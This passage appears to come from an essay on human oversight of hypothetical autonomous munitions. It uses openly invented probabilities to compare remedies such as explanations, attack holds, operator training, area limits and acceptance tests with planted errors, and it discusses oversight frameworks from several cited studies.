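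Anything that makes nominations more reliable also gives the operator less reason to check them. A better classifier does this, and a rule can too. Suppose a rule keeps the munitions out of any area with more than 100 civilian vehicles, and the commander finds an area with 98 civilian vehicles and the same 20 military ones. The same classifier now makes 19 correct nominations and 2 false ones, so 91% are correct instead of 49%. The operator sees a false nomination only about once every 20 minutes.

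Software updates can undo training even when they make the software more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with an online game in which workers and an AI sorted objects into defective and sound ones. A worker who accepted the AI's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. The worker could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

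Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced errors on objects that the AI used to get right, they did worse than workers whose AI stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The munitions' operators would probably adapt more slowly, because they seldom find out whether the AI was right, while the workers found out after every round. People also often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, according to research cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025).

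Engineers can reduce this problem by penalising new errors when they retrain the software. Bansal and colleagues found that this could make an update more compatible with the old version without much loss of accuracy. They measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. That measure could be misleading for the munitions. The classifier gets about 960 of the 980 civilian vehicles right. An update that wrongly flagged 12 of those 960 would still score nearly 99%, even though the operator had learned to expect none of those 12 errors. An army would do better to ask for a list of the new errors.

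### Three probabilities in a row

These conflicts are easier to weigh with numbers. The probabilities used here are invented, like the munitions, and no experiment has measured them.

An operator can stop a false nomination only if the information on the screen is enough to show that the vehicle is civilian. The operator must then doubt the nomination and decide to abort, and the abort must arrive in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight in much the same way. It covers whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and then whether they are able to act and have a workable way to do so.

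Suppose the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.45, each conditional on the previous step succeeding. Their product is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.252, so the operator stops about 5 of the 19.6 false nominations and lets 14.7 through. When the operator needed exactly 16 seconds every time, no abort arrived in time. Here 16 seconds is the average, and slightly fewer than half of the aborts beat the 15-second deadline.

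The table adds one measure at a time:

| Measures in place | Information suffices | Operator doubts | Abort arrives in time | False nominations | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 19.6 | 14.7 |
| Better explanations | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 19.6 | 16.3 |
| and a 20-second hold | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 19.6 | 7.2 |
| and training | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 19.6 | 4.6 |
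| and an area with a tenth of the civilian vehicles | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 2.0 | about 0.5 |

Better explanations alone make the mission more dangerous. If the operator's response times average 16 seconds with a standard deviation of 8, about 4 seconds of extra reading would lower the probability of responding within the 15-second window from 0.45 to 0.25. The hold lengthens that window to 35 seconds, which makes the explanations useful. With the hold alone, about 9 civilian vehicles would be hit, compared with 7.2 when the operator has both.

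The weakest of the other steps limits the improvement from any one measure. As long as only 45% of aborts arrive in time, about 11 false nominations would get through even if the operator had perfect information and judgement.

The choice of area makes by far the largest difference. With this measure alone, the munitions would hit about 1.5 civilian vehicles, compared with 4.6 with the other three measures combined. But the commander needs an area that has few civilian vehicles and still contains the military ones. If no such area exists, the commander has to decide whether a mission that hits four or five civilian vehicles is acceptable.

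### What the calculation leaves out

The table leaves out lawful attacks that the operator stops by mistake. Suppose the operator wrongly doubts one in five of the 19 correct nominations. With the 15-second window, most of these mistaken aborts arrive too late, and the operator spares only about 1.7 military vehicles. With the hold, nearly all arrive in time, and the number rises to 3.6. Training could produce the table's 0.85 either by making operators more suspicious or by making them better at recognising vehicles. With the hold in place, operators who were only more suspicious might doubt 35% of correct nominations and spare about 6 vehicles, while those who recognised vehicles better might doubt only 10% and spare fewer than 2.

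The table also assumes that nominations arrive one at a time. In fact some overlap, and by a rough estimate the resulting wait would lower the chance of a timely abort with the hold from 0.95 to a little over 0.8. The third row would then show about 9 civilian vehicles hit instead of 7.

Changing one probability can change the others. In the area with few civilian vehicles, the operator may grow careless because most nominations are right. If the chance of doubting a false nomination fell from 0.85 to 0.5, the munitions would hit about one civilian vehicle per mission instead of one every two missions. That is still far fewer than in the original area.

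Bad weather is a more serious problem because it can affect every step at once. If snow raised the classifier's error rate on civilian vehicles from 2% to 20%, the 98 civilian vehicles would again produce 19.6 false nominations, and the advantage of the area would be gone. Snow would also make the video less clear. If the information were sufficient only 60% of the time, about 10 civilian vehicles would be hit, even with the other two probabilities unchanged.

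Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe the same difficulty in computer security in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In their model, four layers of defence reduce the success rate of one kind of attack on AI systems from 40% to 6%, but also block 4.9% of harmless requests. They warn that multiplying the layers' effects assumes the layers fail independently, and doesn't work when one cause defeats several.

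An update can also reverse a gain. Suppose engineers cut the false nominations in the original area from 19.6 to 12, but all 12 are vehicles of kinds the operator has learned to trust. If the operator doubts only 30% of them, then with explanations and the hold in place, the munitions hit about 9 civilian vehicles, compared with 7.2 before the update.

### Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini's three elements

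Amoroso and colleagues propose combining three measures, mainly for decision-support systems. Designers would fit the software to human limits, for instance by slowing high-stakes decisions and flagging situations where people are likely to rely on it too much. Armies would define who is responsible for what at every stage from design to use. Training would teach people to question the software as well as operate it.

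This combination suits the cognitive limit best. The deliberate slowing also deals with the conflict between explanations and time, which a list of separate remedies could easily miss. For the munitions, the combination would probably lead to something like the third or fourth row of the table. Amoroso and colleagues start from the Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons, which includes a limit on the area, but the three elements do not include one. Amoroso and colleagues also require that people be able to assess whether the software's output is true, but they propose no test of whether people can. An army could therefore adopt all three elements in good faith without learning that its operators still miss a quarter of the errors.

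### A Dutch framework and what the army made of it

*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024) presents a wider framework, a grid of nine boxes. Its rows are the weapon's technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that supervise them, and its columns are the periods before, during and after use. Each box should contain some means of control. For ordinary weapons, the Dutch armed forces can fill all nine. For example, they have rules of engagement before use, and after each use of a weapon, a report goes through the military police to the public prosecutor.

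Verdiesen finds two gaps in the oversight of autonomous weapons, both during use. Nobody controls the particular actions by which the weapon reaches its goal, and no independent institution monitors it while it operates. The six munitions do allow some control of their actions, because the operator can abort. But an abort that stops a quarter of the false nominations provides only nominal control.

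Verdiesen adds a method called Glass Box to close the gaps. People translate a value such as safety into requirements that someone can check from outside, such as staying within a boundary, and then monitor whether the system meets them, without having to understand the software's internal calculations. Verdiesen says the framework still needs validation with a structured scientific method.

*Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis by Schipper (2025), has since examined how the framework might work in the Dutch army, using three policy documents and 11 interviews with people from the operational, legal and technical sides. Schipper concludes that the framework is good at showing where oversight is missing but doesn't provide the solutions. Schipper also finds a third weak box, the technical requirements set before use. Interviewees questioned what the score in a seemingly precise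 rule, such as "attack only above 95% confidence", implies about the real risk of hitting the wrong thing.

Schipper found the Glass Box method suitable for boundaries, waiting times and complete records, but not for telling civilians from fighters. For example, the munitions could stay inside their area, wait the full 35 seconds and record everything, and still hit the farmer's truck. An observer who checked only those requirements would find nothing wrong.

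These findings come from one army whose autonomous weapons were not yet fully operational, and Schipper could not see classified material, so they are stronger evidence of expected problems than of actual ones. But the lack of a link between a technical threshold and actual errors is a problem for any army that relies on confidence scores.

Verdiesen's grid covers more than the list by Amoroso and colleagues because it includes what happens after an attack and who supervises the supervisors. Both proposals would help an army find out what is missing, but neither sets a level of performance below which the army must not use the weapon.

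### The order of adoption

The last row of the table would be the same whatever order an army adopted the measures in, but the rows in between would not. An army that began with explanations and then ran out of money would be worse off than before. A safer order for the munitions would be:

1. Decide how many civilian vehicles a mission may be expected to hit, and reject areas where even a good operator could not keep to that number.
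2. Program the munitions to stay inside the chosen area and to wait before each attack.
3. Design the explanations, and measure how long operators take to read them.
4. Train operators on that version of the software and display.
5. Test the operators and the munitions together.

Training comes late because a new display or classifier can make it outdated. If engineers change either one, the army has to return to the third step, or to the first if the error rates have changed. The length of the hold may also need adjusting once the reading time is known, because the 20 seconds in the example are enough for 4 seconds of reading but might not be enough for 15.

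### An acceptance test with planted errors

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of ways to test human oversight, from simple checklists to expensive trials that measure whether it works. The original munitions would do well on a checklist because they have an abort button, a live display, a trained operator and an accountable commander, but they would still hit 14.7 civilian vehicles per mission.

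A trial has to include the whole team and its surroundings. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) did this by putting physicians in a simulated ward with a realistic mannequin, a patient chart, an experimenter playing a nurse and an AI that recommended treatment. An equivalent trial for the munitions would use a real control station with realistic radio delays, superiors who ask questions over the headset, and simulated munitions that fly the full 40 minutes.

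The testers would plant errors at times the operator doesn't know. These should include both false nominations and dangers that trigger no warning. Airports have long tested screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of guns or explosives into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

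The planted errors have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that some of the airport images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. An operator who learned to spot badly edited trucks would pass the test and still miss real mistakes. Testers can partly avoid this problem by using recordings of the classifier's actual false nominations.

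Suppose the army requires teams to hit fewer than one civilian vehicle per mission on average. If hits occur independently, a team could show this with 95% confidence by hitting no more than 12 civilian vehicles in 20 simulated missions, which take a little over 13 hours. A team that averages half a vehicle per mission would pass about four times in five. With the original munitions, the team would probably fail during the first mission. Each mission contains false nominations at their normal rate, so the test doesn't make operators unusually suspicious.

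The pass mark needs a second number, for lawful attacks stopped by mistake, as in the operators' own exam. For each failure, the testers should record whether the information was inadequate, the operator had no doubt, or the abort was late, so that the army can choose the right remedy. More training would waste money if most of the aborts were late.

The army should also compare the team with the munitions operating alone. In the healthcare review, 76 of the 87 studies that compared people working with AI to people working alone reported positive outcomes. But In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a growing body of research in which people and AI together often do worse than a highly reliable AI would alone. These findings are compatible, because a person can do better with an AI's help and still change some of its correct answers to wrong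 ones. An army might still want an operator who stops more lawful attacks than wrong ones, but it should know how many of each the operator stops.

### Who is responsible for each part

Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI system for hiring and found that two people were formally responsible for overseeing it, so each could leave the job to the other. The munitions involve many more people. The commander could answer for the area, the engineers for the hold and the quality of the information, and the head of training for how well operators recognise vehicles. An office outside the weapon's chain of command would run the test. One senior officer also has to answer for the combined result, because the whole team could fail even if every part met its own target.

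These people need the power to change the things they are responsible for. For example, a head of training who learns of software updates only after they arrive can't keep operators up to date.

### Monitoring after the test

People still need to watch the weapon in use, even if it tested well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways that software which carries out tasks by itself could fail, so people have to assess it while it runs. The munitions can take fewer actions than this software, but they operate in almost as wide a variety of places.

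It is useful to monitor how often the operator doubts a nomination, because the army can count this without knowing what each vehicle really was. In the area with 98 civilian vehicles, an operator who wrongly doubts one correct nomination in five should doubt about five nominations per mission, counting both correct and false ones. If the number falls to one and stays there, the operator has probably stopped looking. If it jumps to 15, the conditions may have changed.

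It also needs to find that out for at least some of the attacks. Schipper notes that the records may be destroyed along with the weapon, and that suppliers may control the data. Schipper's interviewees suggested sending separate drones to record attacks. The munitions could also transmit their images to the control station before they strike, if the link works.

Planting errors during real missions is riskier than at an airport, where a false image delays screening by a few seconds. A planted nomination could occupy the operator while a munition attacked a real farm truck. Armies should therefore plant errors in exercises, or at most during periods when no munition is close to attacking.

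### When the team fails

Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen where meaningful oversight isn't achievable. For a weapon, the simplest rule is not to use it in those conditions until the team has passed the test. The army has to set the pass mark before it sees the results, so that it can't lower the mark to fit them. A pass should also expire when engineers update the classifier, the display changes, or the mission moves to terrain the test didn't cover. Schipper found no such formal triggers in the Dutch army for repeating a weapon's legal review after an update.

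A failed test doesn't necessarily rule out the weapon everywhere. For example, munitions that search for warships far from any civilian vessel might meet the limit without an operator's help.

Somebody will want to suspend the rule in an emergency. If the law allows that at all, it should require a named senior official to suspend the rule in writing, for one mission at a time, and to state the expected number of civilian vehicles in the document.

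### If rivals do not slow down

The obvious military objection is that an enemy will not wait 20 seconds. An army that adopts the hold, trains for longer and refuses some missions could lose to one that does none of this. Amoroso and colleagues take this pressure seriously. They prefer a treaty but acknowledge that relations between the major powers are poor and that some states are withdrawing from the ban on anti-personnel mines. Their second choice is for each country to write the requirements into its own doctrine and manuals.

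A treaty would also be hard to verify, because the hold is a software setting that an army could change from 35 seconds to 15 after the inspectors had left. Each side might suspect the other of doing so. Restraint will therefore have to rest largely on reasons that apply even if the enemy doesn't reciprocate.

One such reason is that hitting farm trucks wastes weapons. Without any of the remedies, the munitions use about 15 charges per mission on civilian vehicles, nearly half of all the charges that land. With explanations in place, adding the hold saves about 9 of those charges. But the operator mistakenly spares two or three more military vehicles than with the 15-second window, and others drive into cover. Striking faster does not necessarily make an army more effective if half of its shots hit the wrong targets. Whether the hold is a good exchange depends on how many military vehicles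 escape.

Another reason is legal. An army must still distinguish civilians from fighters even if its enemy does not.

The objection is much stronger for weapons such as a ship's missile defence gun, which could not stop a missile in time with a 20-second hold. But exempting that gun is no reason to drop the hold for attacks on parked trucks.

Restricting the area has a different drawback. An enemy that learns the army keeps these munitions away from civilian traffic can park its tanks in a town. Doing this to shield the tanks is illegal, but it may well work. The army would then have to use something slower, such as a drone whose crew watches one vehicle for an hour before deciding whether to strike, and some of the tanks would get away.
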